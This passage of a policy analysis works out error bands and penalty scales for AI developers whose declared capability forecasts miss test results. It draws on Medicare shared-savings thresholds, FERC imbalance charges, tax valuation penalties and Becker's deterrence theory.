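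The method assumes that past and future misses are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) states the basic result only for independent or exchangeable data. A new way of training models can break this condition. Howe studied 466 runs of small models that suddenly learn to generalize, and one forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps with very few false alarms. When Howe tested the same approach on runs with altered training, the warning time collapsed because the alterations disrupted the signals that had suppressed false alarms. An error margin based on last year's misses could fail in the same way when developers change their training methods.

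### How much understatement a band catches

A band catches an understatement when the miss falls outside it. A developer that declares $u$ points less than its honest forecast adds $u$ to every miss, so the chance of catching it is

$$P\left(Z > \frac{b-u}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard bell-curve variable, $b$ is the width of the band and $\sigma$ is the spread. With a spread of 12 points, the choice of false-penalty rate has these effects.

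| False-penalty rate | Band | Catches a 10-point understatement | Catches a 20-point understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.9 points | 7% | 25% |
| 5% | 19.7 points | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 15.4 points | 33% | 65% |
| 20% | 10.1 points | 50% | 80% |

These odds apply to a developer that understates its forecasts by a fixed amount. A developer that knows the width of the error margin will instead choose its understatement to fit that width, as the analysis of tolerance bands found.

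Letting 5% of honest forecasts fall outside the band is only a convention. The rate should depend on the consequences for the developer. If the developer owes tens of millions of dollars, even 5% looks high, since on average one honest developer in a group of 20 would pay each year. If the regulator only opens an inquiry, 20% seems tolerable. About four of 20 honest forecasts would then lead to an inquiry each year, as would half of all 10-point understatements.

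Judging several models together makes it easier to catch developers that understate their forecasts, without penalizing honest developers more often. With four models, the error margin that penalizes 5% of honest developers shrinks to 9.9 points. A developer that understates every forecast by 10 points is then caught about 51% of the time, and one that understates by 20 points about 95% of the time.

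The gain disappears if the developer understates only once. A single 20-point understatement among three honest declarations raises the average by only 5 points. The regulator would catch it 21% of the time, compared with 51% if it judged that model alone. The regulator could apply both tests, each with a 2.5% false-penalty rate, to keep the combined rate at or below 5%.

Averaging four tests of one model is quicker than waiting for four models, but it reduces the spread less because the misses on those tests are correlated. If the correlation between any two were 0.5 (an invented figure), the average of four would have a spread of 9.5 points. The band would be 15.6 points wide and would catch a 10-point understatement 28% of the time.

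### Medicare's margin for chance

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people, already uses a formula to set a margin for luck. In its Shared Savings Program, groups of doctors and hospitals called accountable care organizations receive part of the savings when their patients cost less than a target. Medical costs vary by chance, so a group can beat its target without doing anything differently. The law therefore requires a minimum savings rate that accounts for "normal variation" and depends on the number of patients (CMS 2011).

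The sliding scale still applies to groups that share savings but not losses, according to the federal regulation as of 9 July 2026 (eCFR, *Calculation of shared savings and losses under the BASIC track*). CMS's *Shared Savings and Losses, Assignment and Quality Performance Standard Methodology* gives the current figures. A group with 5,000 patients, the normal minimum for taking part, must save at least 3.9% before it receives anything. The required savings rate falls to 2.5% at 20,000 patients, 2.2% at 50,000, and 2.0% at 60,000 or more. A group that shrank to 500 patients would have to save 12.2%.

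The scale follows the same logic as averaging over models. DeLia, Hoover and Cantor (2012), in *Statistical Uncertainty in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, reproduced it with the formula

$$T_n = Z^* \times \frac{CV}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $Z^*$ is the multiplier for the chosen error rate (1.645 for 5%), and $CV$ is the standard deviation of one patient's yearly cost divided by the average cost, which they put at 2.15. Replace patients with models and $CV$ with 12 points, and the result is the band for an average of $n$ models.

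CMS accepted a 10% chance of rewarding a group of 5,000 patients that had saved nothing, but only a 5% chance for a group of 20,000 and 1% for a group of 50,000. A uniform 5% error rate would have raised the savings required of the smallest groups from 3.9% to 5.0%, which few could reach. The formula implies that even with the lower threshold, a 5,000-patient group that really cut its costs by 3% would qualify only about 38% of the time, compared with about 80% for a group of 50,000. An AI regulator that copied this approach might accept a 10% false-penalty rate for a single model, giving a 15.4-point band, and 1% for an average of nine, giving 9.3 points.

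CMS has far better data than an AI regulator would. Its program covers 12.6 million patients in 511 organizations, according to Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026). Yet the estimates of $CV$ that DeLia and colleagues collected from other studies ranged from 1.32 to 2.60. Since health economists with real patient records disagree by about a factor of two, a range of 6 to 18 points for AI forecasts is not surprising.

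Groups that share losses as well as savings may choose their own margin: zero, a fixed rate between 0.5% and 2%, or the sliding scale. The same margin applies to savings and losses. A wide margin protects a group from paying for bad luck but also makes it harder to earn a reward. An AI developer would have no reward to earn, so if it could choose its own margin, it would always take the widest.

### Correcting for a tendency to underestimate

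If honest forecasts are too low on average, a band centered on zero will penalize too many honest developers. When forecasts are 6.6 points too low on average, as in the survey, a 19.7-point band has a false-penalty rate of about 14%. Adding 6.6 points to the band would bring the rate back to 5%.

But the survey average has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true bias could easily be zero. If it is, the wider band would penalize only 1.4% of honest forecasts, but it would catch 9% of 10-point understatements, down from 21%.

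Developers are better placed than the regulator to correct this bias. A developer that knows its past forecasts ran 6.6 points low can add 6.6 to its next one, but it has no reason to do so if the regulator has already built the bias into the band. The regulator could publish the average miss each year and leave the band unchanged. If the bias persisted for several years, the regulator might reasonably step in, for example once the average exceeded twice its standard error. With a 12-point spread, an average of 6.6 would need at least 14 independent misses to pass that test.

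### Surprises that hit every developer at once

Averaging over more cases reduces only the chance errors that are independent from case to case. DeLia and colleagues had to assume that no shock affects all of a group's patients together, an assumption they call "admittedly very strong". Adding patients would not reduce such shocks. If the shocks had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point (an invented figure), a group of 50,000 that saved nothing would earn a reward nearly 6% of the time instead of 1%.

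Suppose that half of the variance in misses comes from surprises shared by the whole AI industry, such as a new training technique. Each honest developer still has a 5% chance of exceeding a 19.7-point band, but several are more likely to exceed it in the same year. With ten honest developers, three or more would be penalized about one year in 87 if misses were independent, and about one year in 16 with the shared surprises.

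The regulator's record of past misses is less reliable when the misses all come from one year, because they share the same industry-wide surprise. If the regulator set the error margin at the largest of 19 misses from a single year, roughly 15% of honest developers would exceed it the next year, on average. The regulator should therefore spread its record over as many years as it can.

*(The 15% figure, like the others here, assumes that a year's shared surprise is independent of the next year's.)*

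One remedy is to subtract the other developers' average miss that year from each developer's own miss. With nine other developers, the remaining spread is about 8.9 points, and a 14.7-point band gives a 5% false-penalty rate. This band detects a 10-point understatement 30% of the time and a 20-point one 72% of the time, both better than the ordinary band. However, if every developer understated by 10 points, the adjustment would remove the whole understatement. This is a real danger because there are so few companies, and they all use similar advisers and face the same obligations.

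Medicare limits a similar adjustment. Part of each group's target depends on CMS's forecast of national spending growth, and if that forecast is too low, every group appears to overspend. A rule published in November 2026 limits the forecast to at most 1 percentage point below actual growth or 1.5 points above it, according to National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026). CMS applied the lower limit retroactively to groups that started in 2024, 2025 or 2026, and delayed its settlement for 2025 to do so. An AI regulator could likewise forgive only the part of the industry's average miss above, say, 5 points, so that developers would still have some reason to prepare for surprises.

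Shared surprises also reduce the benefit of judging several models together. Suppose a developer trains two models a year and the regulator averages the forecast errors of four. If half of the variance is shared within each year, the band has to be 12.1 points wide instead of 9.9 with no shared variance, and its chance of catching a persistent 10-point understatement falls from 51% to 39%.

### Lead time and revisions

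A forecast made 18 months ahead deserves more room than one made three months ahead. If errors grow with the square root of time, a 12-point spread at one year implies these bands at a 5% rate:

| Months between declaration and test | Spread | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 19.7 |
| 18 | 14.7 | 24.2 |

The same rule lets the regulator pool forecasts made at different distances. It divides each past miss by the square root of its lead time, so a 10-point miss at three months counts the same as a 20-point miss at twelve. Nobody has shown that AI forecast errors grow this way. The regulator could instead estimate the pattern from past errors. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) fits a curve for the chosen percentile, then corrects it by the conformal method, so the margin widens where past errors were larger. That would probably take many more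 than 19 forecasts.

A band that widens with lead time rewards early declarations. By declaring 18 months ahead instead of 12, the developer in the running example would get a band 4.4 points wider, worth $4.4 million at the invented rate of $1 million per point. The regulator could prevent this by requiring every developer to declare in the month before training starts.

Revisions during training narrow the forecast further. If the developer has to update its forecast partway through the run, and the remaining spread is then 6 points (another invented figure), the updates should have a standard deviation of √(12² − 6²), or about 10.4 points. An honest developer should revise down as often as up, because if it expected to revise upward, it should have started with a higher forecast.

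The regulator can also check how developers revise their forecasts. If it averaged the revisions of four models, it would have about a 61% chance of catching a developer that always started 10 points low and later corrected itself, compared with 51% if it used the final scores. The revisions are more informative because they leave out the luck of the last part of training. A developer could avoid detection by never correcting its forecast, but the regulator would then measure its final miss against the narrower band for revised forecasts.

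Checking both the revision and the final score at 5% would penalize almost 10% of honest developers. At 2.5% each, the bands would be 20.4 points for the revision and 11.8 points for the final miss. Developers would have to update their forecasts at fixed points in training, because if they could choose when to revise, they would do so only when it suited them.

### Protecting the record from manipulation

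Each year's misses would help set later bands, so developers could gain by distorting them. The risk is greatest if the regulator measures misses from declarations instead of internal forecasts. Suppose it starts with no band, and developers like the one in the example declare 68 when they expect 60. Their models score 8 points below the declaration on average, and the 95th percentile of their misses is only 11.6 points above it. The padding makes forecasting look easier than it is. If the regulator set the band at 11.6 points, a developer that honestly declared 60 would exceed it 17% of the time.

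The error reverses once the band is 11.6 points wide. Developers then lower their declarations by 11.6 points, their misses grow by the same amount, and the next update widens the band to 23.3 points. Each update adds another 11.6 points, so after six updates developers would declare zero.

Setting the band only from the spread of the misses around their average would stop this spiral, because lowering every declaration by the same amount doesn't change the spread. This is another argument against correcting for bias. Developers could still widen the band by declaring erratically. If they declared 12 points too high for half of their models and 12 too low for the rest, the apparent spread would rise from 12 to 17 points and the band from 19.7 to 27.9.

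The conformal method is especially easy to manipulate when the record is short, because with 19 past misses the largest alone sets the band. A company could forecast one unimportant model 50 points too low and give everyone a 50-point band. The same miss would raise a prediction limit from about 21 points to about 32. With 39 past misses, the conformal rule uses the second-largest, so a company would need two such misses.

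A simple defense against a company distorting its record is to leave its own misses out of the data that sets its band. The distortion would then help only its competitors. If ten companies each trained two models a year, 18 misses a year would remain for each company's band, one short of the conformal minimum, so the regulator would need a second year of data. The drawback is that the band can't be fitted to how well each company forecasts.

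Excluding a company's own record would also avoid penalizing it for improving. Medicare resets each provider group's spending target based on its recent spending, so a group that saves money faces a lower target next time. Legal 500 reports that CMS, which runs Medicare, is trying to soften this effect by giving groups credit for 75% of a measure of their past savings, up from 50%, in agreements that begin in 2027 or later. If an AI developer's error margin were based on its own past misses, careful forecasting would likewise narrow that margin.

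A new regulator would have no record of past misses, but it could spend two years collecting sealed forecasts and budget papers without charging penalties, which would give it 20 to 60. Developers would know that these misses would set the later bands, so the trial would need the same checks on internal files as the penalty itself. If the regulator had to begin sooner, a band of about 20 points would be a reasonable start. However, the four survey misses alone guarantee only that no more than a fifth of honest developers would exceed that band, and only if developers' forecasts scatter like the survey's.

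## How the penalty should rise with the size of the miss

Misses within a band of about 20 points carry no fine, but the band doesn't determine how much a developer should pay for a miss of 25 or 40 points. One fixed fine for every miss outside the band would be simplest. There are two reasons to charge more for larger misses, though, and they lead to different scales. A larger miss may mean that a more capable model exists without the safeguards it needs, and it may be stronger evidence that the developer understated its forecast.

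### Larger misses and larger harm

In the running example, where the dollar figures for AI are invented, each point of capability that nobody prepared for does $4 million of harm, so a charge of $4 million per point makes the developer pay for the harm it causes. The charge rises in a straight line only because every point does the same harm. If the harm per point doubled after the first ten points, a 20-point miss would do three times the harm of a 10-point miss, and the charge should rise faster to match. Nobody has measured how the harm per point changes as misses get larger, so a straight line is the least arbitrary choice.

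The size of the miss is also only a rough guide to harm. Suppose a tier of safeguards begins at a score of 58. A developer that declares 45 and scores 55 has every safeguard it needs, while one that declares 55 and scores 65 lacks the whole tier, though both missed by 10 points. A harm-based charge should therefore count only the points above the level the developer has prepared for. A developer could then avoid the charge by preparing for more than it declared, which is a good outcome.

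The harm lasts only until the safeguards catch up. If the $4 million covers a six-month gap, it comes to about $22,000 per point per day, and a developer that closed the gap in two months would pay a third of the full charge.

US electricity regulation includes a scale of charges based partly on harm. In Order 890 (2007), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) set charges for generators and customers whose power deliveries or use differ from their schedules. The cost in the table is what the utility spends to make up the difference.

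| Deviation from schedule | Pays for a shortfall | Receives for a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5% (or 2 MW, if larger) | 100% of cost | 100% of cost |
| 1.5% to 7.5% (or 2 to 10 MW, if larger) | 110% | 90% |
| Above 7.5% (or 10 MW, if larger) | 125% | 75% |

RNCREQ's *Engagement #1* (2020), a filing with Quebec's energy regulator, reproduces FERC's reasoning that graduated bands reflect "the link between escalating deviations and potential reliability impacts". Most of the charge is the cost itself, and the surcharge is never more than a quarter of that cost. An AI scale on the same pattern would start at $4 million per point and rise to only $4.4 million and then $5 million.

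The Steel Manufacturers Association wanted FERC to drop the surcharges and bill customers at cost, as organized power markets do. FERC answered that those markets generally adjust generation every five minutes, so companies can respond to prices as they change, and that companies elsewhere need a further incentive. AI developers are more like the companies elsewhere, because building safeguards takes months.

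FERC also declined to add a general penalty for deliberate deviations. It thought the tiers already deterred them, but it let utilities propose extra penalties case by case if they could show a need and define how to identify intent. For AI, the question is whether the size of a miss is evidence of intent.

### The size of a miss as evidence

An employer that can't observe how hard someone works has to pay for results, which also depend on luck. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) shows that further information improves such a contract when it reveals something about the person's effort that the results alone don't. By that test, the penalty should depend on a developer's internal files as well as its forecasting score.

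The weight of a miss as evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the miss is from a developer that understated than from an honest one. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, and the dishonest developer understated by $u$ points, the ratio for a miss of $m$ points is

$$L(m) = \exp\left(\frac{u\,(2m-u)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This grows without limit as $m$ rises, so a larger miss always points more strongly to understatement.

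But the bell curve treats very large surprises as almost impossible. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom allows for more of them. Scaled to the same spread, it gives

$$L(m) = \left(\frac{\sigma^2+m^2}{\sigma^2+(m-u)^2}\right)^2$$

With a 12-point spread and a 10-point understatement, this ratio peaks at a miss of 18 points and then falls back toward 1. A breakthrough that adds 50 points would surprise an honest developer and a dishonest one almost equally. The table also shows the chance that the developer understated, assuming that one in ten developers understates by 10 points and the rest are honest.

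| Miss | Ratio, bell curve | Chance of understatement | Ratio, heavy tails | Chance of understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.4 | 14% | 2.9 | 24% |
| 20 points | 2.8 | 24% | 5.0 | 36% |
| 30 points | 5.7 | 39% | 3.7 | 29% |
| 40 points | 11.4 | 56% | 2.8 | 24% |

Four survey misses are too few to tell which column is closer to the truth. Heavy tails seem more plausible for AI, because one new model can raise the best score a lot, as OpenAI's o3 did on FrontierMath. Under the heavy-tailed curve, about one honestly forecast model in 190 would beat its forecast by more than 40 points, compared with one in 2,300 under the bell curve.

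A scale based only on this evidence would rise to about 20 points and then decline. But a declining penalty would let a developer just past the peak save money by raising its score, so a practical scale would flatten instead.

FERC exempted wind farms and other intermittent generators from the top rate because they are the hardest to forecast and can't always follow their schedules. It refused to exempt them from the middle rate, because it expected them to improve their forecasts if they had a reason to.

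The weakness in the case for flattening is that it assumes understatements are modest. With heavy tails, a 40-point miss is about 147 times as likely from a developer that understated by 40 points as from an honest one. If even one developer in 150 understated by that much, a 40-point miss would be about as likely to come from it as from an honest company. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* identifies the same gap in Holmstrom's argument, whose original version compares only neighboring levels of effort and so leaves out large departures. But a company that understates by 40 points should leave obvious traces in its budget, so an inquiry is a better response to a very large miss than a steeper charge.

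Inquiries may be most useful for medium-sized misses. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb studied contracts that limit how much either side can lose, and found that extra information is most valuable when the result is neither very good nor very bad.

The evidence argument matters mainly for small or cautious developers, and for fairness to unlucky ones. Holmstrom assumed a risk-averse agent because earlier work had shown that the incentive problem can be avoided when the agent is risk-neutral. Similarly, a charge equal to the harm is enough for a large AI company that cares only about average costs and can pay any bill.

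### Tax penalties for wrong valuations

US tax law, by contrast, penalizes extreme errors at a higher rate. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments* adds 20% to the unpaid tax if a taxpayer claims that property is worth at least 150% of its correct value, and 40% if the claim is at least 200%. Smaller cases are exempt, and most corporations owe no penalty unless the errors cost the government more than $10,000 in tax. Congress lowered the thresholds from 200% and 400% in 2006, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial and gross valuation misstatements under chapter 1* still prints the old ones.

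Suppose a company that pays tax at 21% deducts the full value of a property worth $1 million. It owes a penalty of about $42,000 if it claims the property is worth $1.99 million, and $84,000 if it claims $2 million.

A taxpayer can escape the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, under the U.S. Code's *Definitions and special rules*. An appraisal alone is usually not enough. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the appraiser's methods, assumptions, and relationship to the taxpayer also matter. An AI regulator could consider the same factors for the team that produced a developer's forecast.

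Congress removed this defense for taxpayers who grossly overvalue property they donate to charity. *Amended Statute Precludes Reasonable Cause Defense to Penalty* (Tax Notes, 2014) reproduces a Tax Court opinion on the change. In effect, the law treats a claim of twice the correct value as conclusive proof of fault. That is reasonable for property, because a careful owner can usually look up what similar property sold for before filing. An AI developer has no comparable sales to check and could honestly forecast 30 and get 60. The AI rule should therefore keep the defense even for the largest misses.

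### Gain divided by the chance of being caught

The harm and the evidence don't determine how large a penalty must be to deter understatement. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by doing so than from their other options. He quoted Jeremy Bentham's principle that the punishment must outweigh the advantage of the offense. So for a company that cares only about the average outcome, the fine must be at least the gain divided by the chance of being caught.

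Another rule divides the harm by the chance of detection, and FindLaw's entry on law enforcement calls the result the optimal fine. If the regulator tested only half of all models, a harm of $4 million per point would need a charge of $8 million per point. Friedman (1981) contrasts punishments based on the victim's damage with punishments based on the offender's benefit. For capability forecasts, harm is the better basis for penalizing honest misses, because a regulator doesn't want to stop every training run that might surprise someone. Deliberate understatement has no benefit worth preserving, so the penalty for it is better based on the developer's gain.

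The detection rates for a 19.7-point band can be put into Becker's rule. Suppose any miss outside the band brings one fixed fine. Honest developers pay it 5% of the time, so honesty is the cheaper choice only if

$$F \ge \frac{G}{q_u - q_0}$$

where $F$ is the fine, $G$ is the gain from understating, $q_u$ is the chance that an understating developer pays and $q_0$ is the chance that an honest one does.

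| Understatement | Obligations saved | Chance of a fine | Gain ÷ chance | Fine needed, allowing for the honest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $5M | 11% | $46M | $84M |
| 10 points | $10M | 21% | $48M | $63M |
| 20 points | $20M | 51% | $39M | $44M |
| 60 points | $60M | nearly 100% | $60M | $63M |

Small understatements are the hardest to deter because they barely change the chance of a fine. Deterring an understatement as small as one point takes a fine of about $109 million, and removing all incentive to understate takes about $116 million.

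Better detection reduces the fine needed to deter understatement. If the regulator judged four models together, a fine of $87 million on the group would outweigh the $40 million a developer would save by understating each of them by 10 points. Honest developers would then lose about $1.1 million per model to bad luck, compared with $3.2 million under the $63 million fine for single models. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, though he found no theory that explained why.

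### Steps, slopes and caps

With a fixed fine of $116 million, an ordinary one-point difference between testers at the edge of the band could cost a developer the whole fine. Charging for each point beyond the band avoids this. To remove the incentive to understate, the charge has to be $20 million per point, which is the $1 million saved on obligations divided by the 5% chance that the charge applies. A compromise is to cap the total, for example by charging $23 million per point for the first 10 points beyond the band and nothing more after that.

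| Scale beyond a 19.7-point band | Bill for a 25-point miss | Bill for a 40-point miss | Average cost to an honest developer, bell curve | Same, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $116M | $116M | $116M | $5.8M | $3.8M |
| $23M per point for 10 points, then flat | $121M | $230M | $5.2M | $4.6M |
| $20M per point, no cap | $105M | $405M | $5.0M | $7.7M |

If errors follow a bell curve, the three scales give a developer with an honest forecast of 60 the same incentive to declare 60, at a similar average cost. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, the uncapped slope costs honest developers the most, because it charges most for very large misses, which are then the weakest evidence of understatement. All three scales also deter less in that case, because a small understatement adds less to the expected penalty, so the regulator would have to raise the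 rates. The capped slope seems the best of the three. Its penalty levels off where larger misses stop being stronger evidence, and a dispute over one point on the test never involves more than $23 million.

The tiers in real laws are cruder. In the tax example, the last $10,000 of claimed value doubled the penalty. Tiers also encourage bunching just below each threshold, which economists find wherever costs jump. They are easier to explain and enforce, but that probably matters more to a tax authority handling many returns than it would to a regulator with 10 to 30 models a year.

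Tax penalties usefully grow with the tax avoided, but they are low by Becker's rule. A taxpayer who is caught repays the tax plus 20%, so, leaving interest aside, cheating is profitable unless the chance of being caught is at least 83%. At the 40% rate, the threshold is still 71%. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from the reasonable-cause test, the separate fraud penalty or taxpayers' honesty.

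Some people object that a per-point charge sells permission to break the rule. Becker mentions a cartoon in which a police car has a sign listing a $5 fine for every mile over the speed limit, so that drivers can pick a speed they can afford. He answers that a prison term is also a price, measured in time instead of money. The objection has some force for AI, because a rich company could treat $20 million per point as a cost of business. That is acceptable if the charge covers the harm, but nobody knows whether it would.

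### Maximum fines in current law

The maximum fines in current AI laws are for other violations, but they show what legislators have been willing to impose. The California Business and Professions Code caps fines under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. The bill originally allowed $10 million, and legislators cut that to answer its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large developers under SB 53 have at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

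In the running example, a 20-point understatement saves the developer $20 million. A $1 million fine would deter it only if the saving were less than about $0.5 million. The EU's 3% of turnover would reach the $116 million fine only for companies with turnover of about $3.9 billion or more. A start-up with turnover below €500 million would face at most €15 million. Declaring zero saves $60 million in the example, so the start-up would do better to declare zero and pay the fine.

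The gain from understating could be much larger, because obligations can delay a release. Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual revenue and its new model would add 10%, or $2 billion a year. A one-month delay would then cost it about $167 million. The maximum California fine equals what the model would earn in about four and a half hours. The maximum EU fine for the company would be $600 million, which would deter understating only if understating raised the chance of a fine by at least 28 percentage points. With the 19.7-point band, a 20-point understatement raises that chance by 46 percentage points and a 10-point understatement raises it by 16, so the EU maximum would deter the larger understatement but not the smaller.

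A share of turnover works better as a cap on the penalty than as the rate charged per point. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models that they expect to score 60, and the charge is 0.1% of turnover per point, with no band. A start-up with $50 million in turnover would pay $50,000 per point, far less than the $1 million it saves on obligations, so it would declare zero. A company with $20 billion in turnover would pay $20 million per point and declare about 80.

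Economists disagree about whether fines should depend on wealth. Becker thought they should depend on the harm and not directly on the offender's income. Bentham wanted them to be a fraction of the offender's fortune. Friedman concluded that efficient punishments for many crimes vary with income, but found it surprisingly hard to determine whether the rich should pay more or less. For a forecast penalty, Becker's view fits the per-point charge, and turnover should matter only in setting a maximum that exceeds the developer's gain.

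### Discounts for early reports

A regulator could let a developer admit that it understated its forecast before anyone tests the model. With a $63 million fine and a 21% chance of paying it, a developer that understated by 10 points expects to lose about $13 million. It would confess only if the fine were lower than that, which requires a discount of about 79%. A fine of just under $13 million would still exceed the $10 million the developer saved by understating, so the discount would barely weaken deterrence. A 90% discount would cut the fine to $6.3 million, making it profitable to understate and then confess. The regulator could prevent this by immediately imposing the obligations that a confessing developer had avoided.

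The U.S. Code sets the penalty for a transaction with no economic substance at 40% of the unpaid tax, or 20% if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts. A disclosure in an amended return doesn't count if the taxpayer files it after the tax authority has contacted them about an examination. The equivalent deadline for an AI developer would be the day the tester receives the model, or earlier, since the developer can run the test itself first.

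An honest developer may also realize during training that its model will exceed the forecast. If it reports this early, work on safeguards can start sooner. A charge that accumulates daily until the safeguards are in place rewards early reporting without a separate discount. If the model would normally go six months without the safeguards and the developer starts work on them two months earlier, the charge falls by a third.
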